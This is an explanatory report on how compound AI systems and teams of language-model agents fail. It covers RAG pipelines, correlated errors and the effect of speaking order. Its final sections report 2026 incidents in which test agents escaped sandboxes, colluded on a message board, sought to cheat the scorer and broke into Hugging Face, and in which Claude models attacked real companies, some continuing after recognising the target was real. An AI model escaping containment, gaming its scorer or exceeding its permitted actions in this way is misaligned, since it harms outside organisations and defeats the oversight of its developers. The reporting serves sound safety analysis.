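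Engineers with limited time need to know which component to improve first. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found a way to estimate this without building any better components. They studied a system that writes captions for photographs in three steps:

1. A detector lists words for the objects and activities in the picture.
2. A language model, which doesn't receive the picture, uses the words to write 500 possible captions.
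3. A reranker compares the captions with the picture and picks one.

The researchers paid people online to correct each component's output, fed the corrections back into the system and asked people to rate the final captions for 1,000 images.

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
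| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities didn't help. The language model couldn't always turn a correct list into a sensible sentence and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, people removed the word "computer" from the list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses, so the new caption described a person and was worse than the original.

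The fall from 57.8% to 57.1% is only seven images, so differences between raters could explain it. Correcting all three components together gained 29.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 27.5 points from adding up the gains of correcting each one separately. Better components usually helped this system, even though some captions got worse.

Improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, which the designers had expected to help most. They couldn't have learned this from a separate score for each component. The full set of corrections cost $1,850, much less than building three better models. But the experiment estimates the effect of near-perfect components, which the designers might never be able to build, and the later models weren't retrained after the earlier ones were corrected. The method also works only if people can read what one component sends to the next.

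### Fair parts, unfair whole

A system can also lose a desirable property when none of its components makes a mistake. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) show in *Fairness Under Composition* that this can happen with fairness. They focus mainly on *individual fairness*, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For example, two people who are equally qualified for a job should have the same chance of seeing an advertisement for it.

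Suppose Maya and Tom are equally qualified, and an employer bids with a probability of 0.5 to show each of them a job advertisement. A shop selling household goods also bids, with a probability of 0.8 for Maya, who buys such goods often, and 0.2 for Tom, who rarely does. This is also fair, because their buying habits are relevant to the shop. But the web page has room for only one advertisement, and the shop pays more, so it wins whenever both bid.

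Each person sees the job advertisement only if the employer bids and the shop doesn't. For Maya, the chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10. For Tom, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40. Tom is four times as likely to see it, although the employer treated them identically.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks on which people differ in relevant ways, there are classifiers that are fair separately but unfair when they compete, whatever rule decides between them. Some pairs of fair classifiers stay fair when they compete. If the shop had bid for Maya and Tom equally often, for example, both would still have had the same chance of seeing the job advertisement. Dwork and Ilvento also cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker, who found that advertising meant to be gender-neutral can reach men and women unevenly because other advertisers compete harder for some groups.

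Dwork and Ilvento propose changing how the system combines the classifiers, but not the classifiers themselves. The system first picks an advertiser at random, then lets only that advertiser decide whether to bid. If the advertisers are equally likely to be picked, Maya and Tom each see the job advertisement with a probability of 0.25. On average, the employer reaches as many people as before, but the shop reaches half as many, and the advertising space is empty more often. An advertising company that adopted this remedy would therefore lose money.

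### Language models with search

Many AI systems use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer using the best passages. Developers can add a reranker to sort the passages, or a *quality gate* to reject or revise weak material. They usually test such additions one at a time.

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) tested 450 configurations to find out whether the separate gains add up. They scored retrieval from 0 to 1 by how high the relevant documents ranked in the first ten results. A simple system scored 0.412. Three changes had each improved the score on their own. If their gains had added up, a system with all three would have scored 47% higher, at about 0.60, but it scored only 17% higher, at about 0.48.

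Levy and colleagues think the changes partly did the same job. A reranker, for instance, already removes some of the unsuitable passages that another change would have caught. The combined system also differed from the simple one in other ways, so overlap may not explain the whole shortfall. It still outperformed the simple system, so this is a milder problem than a self-defeating improvement.

The gains in *faithfulness*, or how well the retrieved passages support the answer, combined much better. The separate tests predicted an improvement of 28%, and the best full system achieved 32%. Interactions between pairs of components explained less than 20% of the variation in faithfulness, the threshold the researchers had set before the experiment. A language model produced the faithfulness scores, and another model's scores agreed with them only moderately.

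The best design also depended on the number of documents. A simpler system scored higher on retrieval with 5,000 or 15,000 documents, but a more elaborate one did better with 25,000 or more and was 13.7% ahead at 200,000. A small trial could therefore have led to the wrong choice, as with Braess's shortcut.

Larger models don't always help either. In a comparison from *RAGExplorer* (2026), a system with a larger retrieval model and a larger reranker answered 55% of questions correctly, while one with smaller versions of both answered 59%. This is only one comparison, and *One Size Does Not Fit All!* (2026) found that stronger components generally improved results, though not at every step.

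An upgrade that helps on average can still harm particular users. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, an established keyword-search method, with three newer ones. On one set of 3,452 questions, BM25 found a relevant passage among its first ten results for 1,600 questions, and E5, one of the newer methods, did so for 2,959. E5 succeeded on 1,422 questions that BM25 missed but failed on 63 that BM25 handled. When the researchers counted only the top result, the new methods lost between 8.6% and 37.5% of BM25's successes, depending on the method and the questions.

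On another set of questions, E5 lost 156 of BM25's successes, but only 33 of these losses turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The language model had usually been wrong even with BM25's passages. But this model had not been trained on BM25's results, so the test can't show what happens when a later model has adapted to an earlier one. Taking passages alternately from the old and new methods reduced the losses. It lowered the overall gain on some sets of questions and raised it on others.

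Developers can also replace the language model, often by changing only its name in the software and keeping the instructions they wrote for the old one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured the effect on systems that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Qwen 3.0 got wrong 22.6% of the judgements that Qwen 2.5 had got right, while the loss from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash was only 2.3%. The loss also depended on the instructions. In an earlier Gemini upgrade, it was 4.8% with one set and 11.5% with another.

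Some of this loss comes from using a different model. Switching from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of correct judgements under one set of instructions, but switching back lost 21.8%. Developers would like to know in advance which answers will get worse, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) concludes that no single warning sign works everywhere. Testing every new version on a list of cases the old system handled correctly is more dependable, although it covers only those cases.

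### A study of 150 incidents

Experiments can show that these failures are possible, but not how often they happen in systems people use. For *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected reports of 150 incidents, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from unnamed companies. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or alert the staff on call.

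The study's figures can't be used to estimate what share of AI failures come from interactions, because the study left out every system with only one component. It also left out failures that nobody noticed or explained. The public cases come mostly from two popular toolkits and the private ones from a few companies, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

Two researchers sorted the incidents by where each failure began. They agreed closely, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but only after two rounds of resolving their differences. The score therefore doesn't show how well two people would agree if they classified the incidents independently.

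| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | Outdated or mismatched search index |
| Generation | 31 | False answers based on poor search results |
| Tools | 29 | A slow tool holding up other components |
| Orchestration (coordinating the steps) | 28 | Endless repeated attempts |
| Integration | 24 | Data of the wrong type |

In a case closely resembling the postcode example, a company's search system used a model to turn documents and questions into lists of numbers, then looked for similar lists. A scheduled job switched to a newer model for the documents but kept the old one for the questions, so the two sets of numbers no longer matched properly. The search still returned the usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones. The problem lasted nine days, until a user complained.

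At least one other case can't have happened as described. Paul and Nandy report that a threshold changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programming languages, and then failed a test for exact equality. Both languages normally round these two values to the same stored number, so the test would have succeeded. Paul and Nandy may have misdescribed a real fault, but readers can't check the private cases for similar mistakes.

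In 51% of the incidents in the study, the system kept running and passed its routine checks while producing bad results. People took an average of 4.2 days to notice these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true average could be longer, because the study couldn't include failures that nobody had found. The exact numbers are uncertain, but the choice of cases alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

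Paul and Nandy also tested remedies by introducing faults into a six-component system. Quality gates caught 73% of the silent failures. Systems with at least three of the remedies recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this was a weak comparison, because many companies already retry failed steps automatically. They also tested only one system, built with small language models from 2024.

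Levy and colleagues got a less favourable result for quality gates. In their tests, faithfulness was highest with two kinds of gate switched off, and in one case the gates led the system to discard 14 of 15 retrieved passages. The findings are compatible because Paul and Nandy measured how gates handle faults, while Levy and colleagues measured how gates affect answers to ordinary questions.

Whether a gate prevents more bad answers than it causes depends on how common faults are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are faulty, and a gate catches 73 of them but spoils 2% of the other 9,900 answers. It prevents 73 bad answers and causes 198. If 1,000 requests were faulty, the same gate would prevent 730 and cause 180. A developer therefore needs to test a gate on a realistic mix of requests before relying on it.

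## Teams of language-model agents

Most of the systems in the previous section pass data along a fixed route. Developers also build teams of *agents*, language models that pursue a task over several steps by using tools or exchanging messages. One agent might search for information, another might write a report, and a third might check it. The agents are often copies of the same model with different instructions.

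A team's *topology* defines which agents receive messages from which others, in what order, and how the team reaches a result. The table shows four common topologies, which designers also combine.

| Arrangement | What each agent reads | Who produces the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The task and the earlier agents' work | The last agent |
| Parallel | Only the task | A vote, a judge, or software that joins the answers together |
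| Coordinator | The part of the task that the coordinator assigns | The coordinator |
| Debate | The task and the other agents' latest answers | A vote or an agreement after several rounds |

A team of agents can work on several things at once, and one agent may catch another's mistake. But a single agent has access to everything read and done for the task, while each agent in a team has access only to its own work and what the others send it.

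Testing the agents one at a time therefore misses some problems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices. It warns that outputs which are valid separately may conflict when combined, and that some behaviours appear only when agents work together. The next section describes real cases of such behaviours from 2026.

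### What the agents send one another

Agents usually write to one another in ordinary sentences. A developer can require a fixed format, but some models have trouble following it. *MASLab* (2025) examined the error logs of AgentVerse, a system in which a language model must first list a set number of new agents in a particular format. With a fairly small model, Qwen 2.5 14B, format errors caused 53% of the failures on one set of exam questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. The researchers chose this case because its results were unusually bad, so the figures aren't typical.

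Agents can misunderstand each other even when their messages are correctly formatted, and software catches these misunderstandings less easily than formatting errors. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) built teams of agents that assessed loan applications. Each agent filled in a structured record with a decision, a confidence score and a short explanation. When an explanation contained a phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", the agent playing the risk manager often treated it as a warning, although the agent that wrote it meant that the risk was acceptable. Refusals were 23% higher than when the same data was worded neutrally.

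### Three agents with the same blind spot

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

If three agents are each right 90% of the time and always make the same errors, their majority vote is also right 90% of the time, and the developer has paid for two extra agents without improving accuracy.

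Real agents fall somewhere in between. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, uses a standard model for such cases. Each agent has a score on each question and answers correctly if the score is above zero. Part of the score varies from question to question in the same way for every agent, and part is the agent's own luck. The common part accounts for a share ρ of the variation. With an unlimited number of agents, the luck averages out, and the majority is wrong whenever the common part alone is bad enough. If α is the error rate of one agent, the majority's error rate is

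Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. For agents that are right 90% of the time, the model gives these results:

| Shared part of the variation (ρ) | Majority of three | Majority of an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 93.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of agents is less accurate than three independent ones.

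A similar limit applies when a team averages numerical estimates. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then n agents are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, a formula that *Hidden Clones* (2026) traces to the statistician Kish. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers were therefore worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of further answers could raise this above 1.7. Thirty answers from the same model were typically worth only 1.1 to 1.3. Using different models helped, but not much.

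Researchers have also found shared errors on multiple-choice questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in a set of more than 12,000. The most popular wrong answer to each question drew between about 23% and 100% of the models, compared with about 23% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every good model "wrong" in the same way.

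*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared as many as 349 models and found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A developer who checks one company's model against another's may therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

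Shared errors can make a majority vote much less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker members alone can't explain this, because 15 independent models that were each right only 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

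Developers can still adjust how many votes a decision needs. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used 28 models' votes on four tasks to choose thresholds according to how serious each kind of mistake is. A committee that reviews software changes might require four votes out of five to approve one if a bad approval does much more harm than a needless rejection. Adjusting the threshold makes better use of the votes, but it can't recover a correct answer that none of the agents gave.

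### Sorting the failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied how teams go wrong in practice. They ran seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks, and six experts examined the records. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups:

- **System design.** An agent repeats a step it has already finished, for example, or loses part of the conversation.
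- **Misalignment between agents.** One agent ignores what another has told it, or restarts the conversation.
- **Verification.** The team doesn't properly check its result.

The experts agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on the scale used in the previous section's incident study. A later version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* contains more than 1,600 annotated records, although the categories come from a close analysis of 150. A language model can also apply the categories, and *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites an accuracy of 94% against the experts' labels.

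The list is less complete for failures outside the agents' conversations. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected problems that software developers had reported on GitHub, and 63% of them matched none of the 14 types. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that can happen only when agents work for different people and hold private information. An agent can communicate clearly and still serve its employer badly, for example by telling a supplier's agent the highest price its employer would pay.

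A list of failures can't show that working in a team caused them, because single agents also repeat steps and skip checks. Some studies, such as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), analysed only incorrect results, so they can't show how often successful teams have the same problems. Changing a team's design and measuring the result gives better evidence. Cemri and colleagues report an improvement of 15.6% after a fix to ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software.

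### When a team beats one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of teams with single agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, usually with three working agents in a team. The single agents and the teams had the same tools and about the same total allowance of text, so a team had to use part of its allowance for messages between agents.

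The table gives average success rates for single agents and two of the four kinds of team. The "separate" agents worked in parallel, and software joined their answers without comparing them.

| Task | One agent | Team with coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 21% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
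| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

Agents that debated did best on web research (34.7%) and office work (66.4%). Every kind of team did much better than a single agent on financial questions.

The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could read news about a merger while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and often stopped before it had looked widely enough.

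By contrast, dividing the work did not help with crafting in Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six pieces of diorite on a grid and crafted the wall. In the team, the coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. Only the third was necessary, because the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The division saved no work and left the agents less text for planning. In Simon's terms, the coordinator had split a strongly connected part.

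The teams of separate agents didn't vote, so their poor results are not evidence against voting. Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how problems spread through the records of the agents' work. Separate agents failed on 63% of tasks overall and single agents on 53.4%, so separate agents actually failed only about 1.2 times as often.

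The study's best-known conclusion is that teams gain little once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but their statistics don't fully support it. Under the strictest check, teams still tended to do well on tasks where a single agent does well, but the result that would show shrinking gains did not hold (p = 0.105). Chance could also produce part of the pattern, because a lucky score for the single agent makes the team's gain look smaller. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, so each result has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The 45% figure is a reasonable basis for testing a single agent first, but it is not a reliable cut-off for deciding whether to use a team.

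Larger teams also need more coordination, much as Brooks found with programmers. In tests of teams of up to nine agents, one of the older Google models did best in a team of seven. Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of ten would need about 157 turns of reasoning, compared with seven for one agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the least text per agent when they had around eight agents. Text per agent does not measure quality, and the total amount of text kept rising as the teams grew.

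### Who speaks first

Bajaj and colleagues, who tested the loan teams, studied the order in which agents respond. They created 5,760 fictional loan applications by combining every value of six features, such as credit score, income, age and a name suggesting the applicant's ethnicity. Four agents assessed each application, one each in the role of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. The sequential teams differed only in the order of their agents. Each agent read everything the earlier ones had written, and the last one decided.

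| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

Approval was lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. Even with the larger Llama model, about 1,250 of the 5,760 applicants must have received different decisions under the two most extreme speaking orders.

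Bajaj and colleagues attribute this to an *information cascade*, in which later agents follow earlier judgments instead of weighing the evidence themselves. Agents using the small model agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors, while those using the large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none.

Close agreement doesn't prove that a cascade took place, because copies of one model may reach the same conclusion from the same facts. That may be why all four agents agreed on many of the applicants. But for roughly one applicant in five, the result depended on the order of the agents. Independent agreement wouldn't produce that effect, so the later agents were probably deferring to the first in those cases.

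*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes related failures in forecasting. In one case, a correct minority view disappeared after the agents criticised one another's answers. In another, the later agents in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

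### Fair because it approves everyone

A parallel team avoids the problem of speaking order because the agents don't read one another's work. In the same loan experiment, four agents assessed each application independently and a fifth, the judge, made the decision. With the small model, this team approved 98.3% of applicants, including 95% of those with low credit scores and 100% of the rest.

A common test of fairness compares approval rates between groups, such as people of different ethnicities. A lender that approves everyone passes, since every group has a rate of 100%, but its decisions are useless for managing risk. Bajaj and colleagues call this *functional collapse*. The small model's sequential teams had at least approved fewer of the applicants with low credit scores (73%) than of those with high scores (88%).

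The large Llama model didn't have this problem. Its parallel team approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. The collapse may therefore be due more to a weak judge than to a flaw in parallel teams. Replacing the judge with a simple count of votes would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

### Does topology matter more than the model?

Bajaj and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that safety and fairness depend on topology and not on the model's size or how well it is aligned with human values. The approval rates they report support only part of this claim.

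| Model | Sequence, average over all orders | Parallel with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 81.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 83.1% | 81.7% |

Switching from a sequence to a parallel team raises the approval rate by 16.9 percentage points with the small model but lowers it by 1.4 points with the large one. Changing the model has little effect in a sequence but changes the parallel team's approval rate by 16.6 points. Because the effect of each choice depends on the other, it makes little sense to say that one matters more in general.

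The paper also claims that larger models make these problems worse. The agreement figures fit this claim, but the other results contradict it. With larger models, the gap between the most and least generous orders fell from 59 points to about 21, and the functional collapse disappeared.

The paper uses many applications but few models and tasks. All the results concern imaginary loans, and detailed figures cover only three of the four models mentioned. For the larger Llama model, the main text gives a range of 14 points and the appendix gives 21.7. The results are good evidence that speaking order can matter a great deal, but they are a weak guide to how much it matters in other systems.

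In the larger study by Kim and colleagues, topology mattered a lot on some tasks. On the financial questions, a coordinator raised average success by 28 points, compared with a gap of about 18 points between single agents from OpenAI and those from the other two companies. Averaged over all six tasks, however, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and the three kinds of team whose members communicated succeeded between 45.2% and 47.7% of the time, because the large gains on the financial questions and losses in Minecraft mostly cancelled out.

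Kim and colleagues also tried to predict success with a formula. Using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, it explained 36.0% of the variation in cases it hadn't been fitted to. Adding measures of how the agents coordinated, along with other details, raised this only to 37.3%. This small increase doesn't show that topology is unimportant, because the coordination measures were the same for every task. The formula was therefore unlikely to reflect that a coordinator helps with company filings but gets in the way of crafting a wall.

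A team of agents could be less useful if one agent using a newer model could do all the work reliably. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on 100 web-research tasks.

| Model | One agent | Best of four teams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The advantage was small for GPT-5.2 and could easily be due to chance. For the two Gemini models, it was larger than the average advantage among the older models. Picking the best of four teams afterwards makes teams look somewhat better than they are. Results from three models on one kind of task also can't establish a trend. The loan experiment can't either, because its small and large Llama models differ mainly in size and come from about the same time.

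The prediction formula had picked the best arrangement in 87% of the earlier test cases, but it was wrong for all three newer models. Each time, it predicted that a coordinator combined with direct messages between agents would do best, and another kind of team did better. A developer who replaces the model therefore needs to compare the arrangements again.

Bajaj and colleagues want developers to test different speaking orders and arrangements before they release a system. They also want regulators to require developers to disclose how the agents interact. Four agents can speak in 24 orders, so a developer can test them all, but eight agents can speak in 40,320. A developer with a larger team could test a random sample of orders and add a few that are likely to give extreme results, such as those where the most cautious agent speaks first or last.

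## Isolation that failed: AI test incidents of 2026

Agents in a team are meant to exchange messages, but developers testing how well an agent can attack computer systems usually want to prevent any contact. They run each agent in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep it from affecting other agents or the outside world. This isolation is the extreme case of decomposition. The designer of a sandbox assumes there are no links between the parts, not even the weak ones that a nearly decomposable system allows, as if every wall in Simon's building insulated perfectly.

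A sandbox protects outsiders and makes test scores meaningful. If one agent finds a solution and passes it to 99 others, the test records 100 successes for a single discovery.

Perfect separation is harder with many agents. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in its sandbox. The chance that at least one agent finds a gap is about 1% with 100 agents and 86% with 20,000. If the gap also lets agents communicate, the others don't have to find it for themselves.

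### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, so other companies depended more than usual on the sandboxes for protection.

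The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Nearly all the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

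The agents had separate sandboxes, but they all installed software through the same service, and the separation failed there. METR understands that the service's makers hadn't designed it to keep users apart. It also had previously unknown security flaws. The programming teams on OS/360 were in a similar position, with separate memory limits but a shared disk.

Faulty tasks gave many agents a reason to look for a way out. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Some of these were impossible because the security flaw that the agent was supposed to use couldn't lead to the answer. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

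OpenAI and METR disagree about why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to steal, while METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it, but they believed that the scorer would also read a record of their work and fail them for cheating. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't included such a check. If so, the agents attacked Hugging Face partly to avoid a check that didn't exist, and could simply have submitted their answers.

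METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it worked. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. Testing one agent at a time wouldn't have revealed what they could do as a group.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. The table follows its own timeline.

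| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a message asking others for a missing file | – |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | Their activity set off a security alert | Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test didn't need to stop |
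| 4–6 July | Their heavy use made the shared service crash | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the flaws they had found |
| 7–8 July | They found new ways to communicate and reach the internet | Testing had resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | – |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert pointed OpenAI to agents' activity inside its own systems. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

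The activity that set off this alert was not part of the attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role.

### Sandbox, model or company?

The attack was possible only because the sandbox had flaws that let the agents reach Hugging Face. OpenAI had just repaired the flaws it knew about, but the agents found others within two days. These flaws don't explain why so many of the agents kept trying to get out.

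The models' behaviour explains more of the failure. They were instructed to use only the security flaw named in the task. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training, which had accidentally rewarded agents for cheating, probing their surroundings and contacting one another through improvised channels. Cheating and probing became more common as training went on.

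In preliminary experiments, the models were up to 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its commercial products. If the number of attackers fell by the same factor, seven of the 700 would remain. Even a few could be dangerous if others follow them. On the message board, participation in the attack rose from about 20% of active agents to more than 90% after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems.

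Responsibility inside OpenAI was divided too. One team had seen the message board in May, and on-call staff saw it in June. Yet in early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise its significance. As with MCAS, some people in the organisation had information that the decision-makers lacked. The evidence for this comes from OpenAI because METR's investigation didn't cover the company's response.

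OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, which it calls a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination mattered, but OpenAI had reason to expect it. Its researchers told METR that since at least May the models had tended to improvise message boards.

METR's account has limits as well. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential material, although METR says any important removals are marked. The researchers couldn't question the main model. The records were too long to read in full, so AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. The researchers caught several of these agents' mistakes and expect others remain. They also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, had misled them.

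### The open connection in Irregular's tests

OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, the company's models reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organisations. All six runs involved simulated networks provided by Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several AI developers.

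In each run, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions said that everything was simulated and there was no internet access. But the connection was open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking through anything.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
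| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | Considered that this might be a real attack, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

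Meta and OpenAI each disclosed that one of their models had also attacked an outside company during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular traced Meta's case to the same problem as Anthropic's. Irregular had no part in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Who was supposed to check?

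Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic had told its models that they were offline, but neither company had checked carefully enough to discover that this was false. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also that some tests need controlled access to be realistic. Anthropic may have assumed the network was always closed, while Irregular treated access as a setting that varied from test to test. This is a guess, because neither company says in its account who was responsible for closing or checking the connection.

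The developers have tended to place the fault with Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that all three pointed to a misconfiguration involving the contractor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also places the misconfiguration in "a third-party evaluation environment". In July, however, Anthropic had said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

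Irregular had also assumed that no real company shared the fictional company's name, but one did. The match would have been harmless on a closed network, but because the connection was open, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. The other two models attacked organisations without any such match, so the open connection was the more serious mistake.

Irregular attributes the match to a human oversight, but adds that the real website was little known and that new websites can appear after a test is written. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted by The Record, objects that these are different causes. Irregular plans to recheck names before each test, but this would directly solve the problem only if the website became relevant after Irregular chose the name.

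Neither company noticed the attacks at the time. The earliest was in April and went undetected for about three months, as the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic. Spot checks would have been unlikely to find the attacks, because reviewers would have needed to read a random 39% of the records, or about 55,000 runs, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the six runs. Automatic monitoring is also difficult, because the models are supposed to carry out attacks in these tests. According to Irregular, existing monitoring software flags most of this legitimate activity too.

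### How much was the models' fault?

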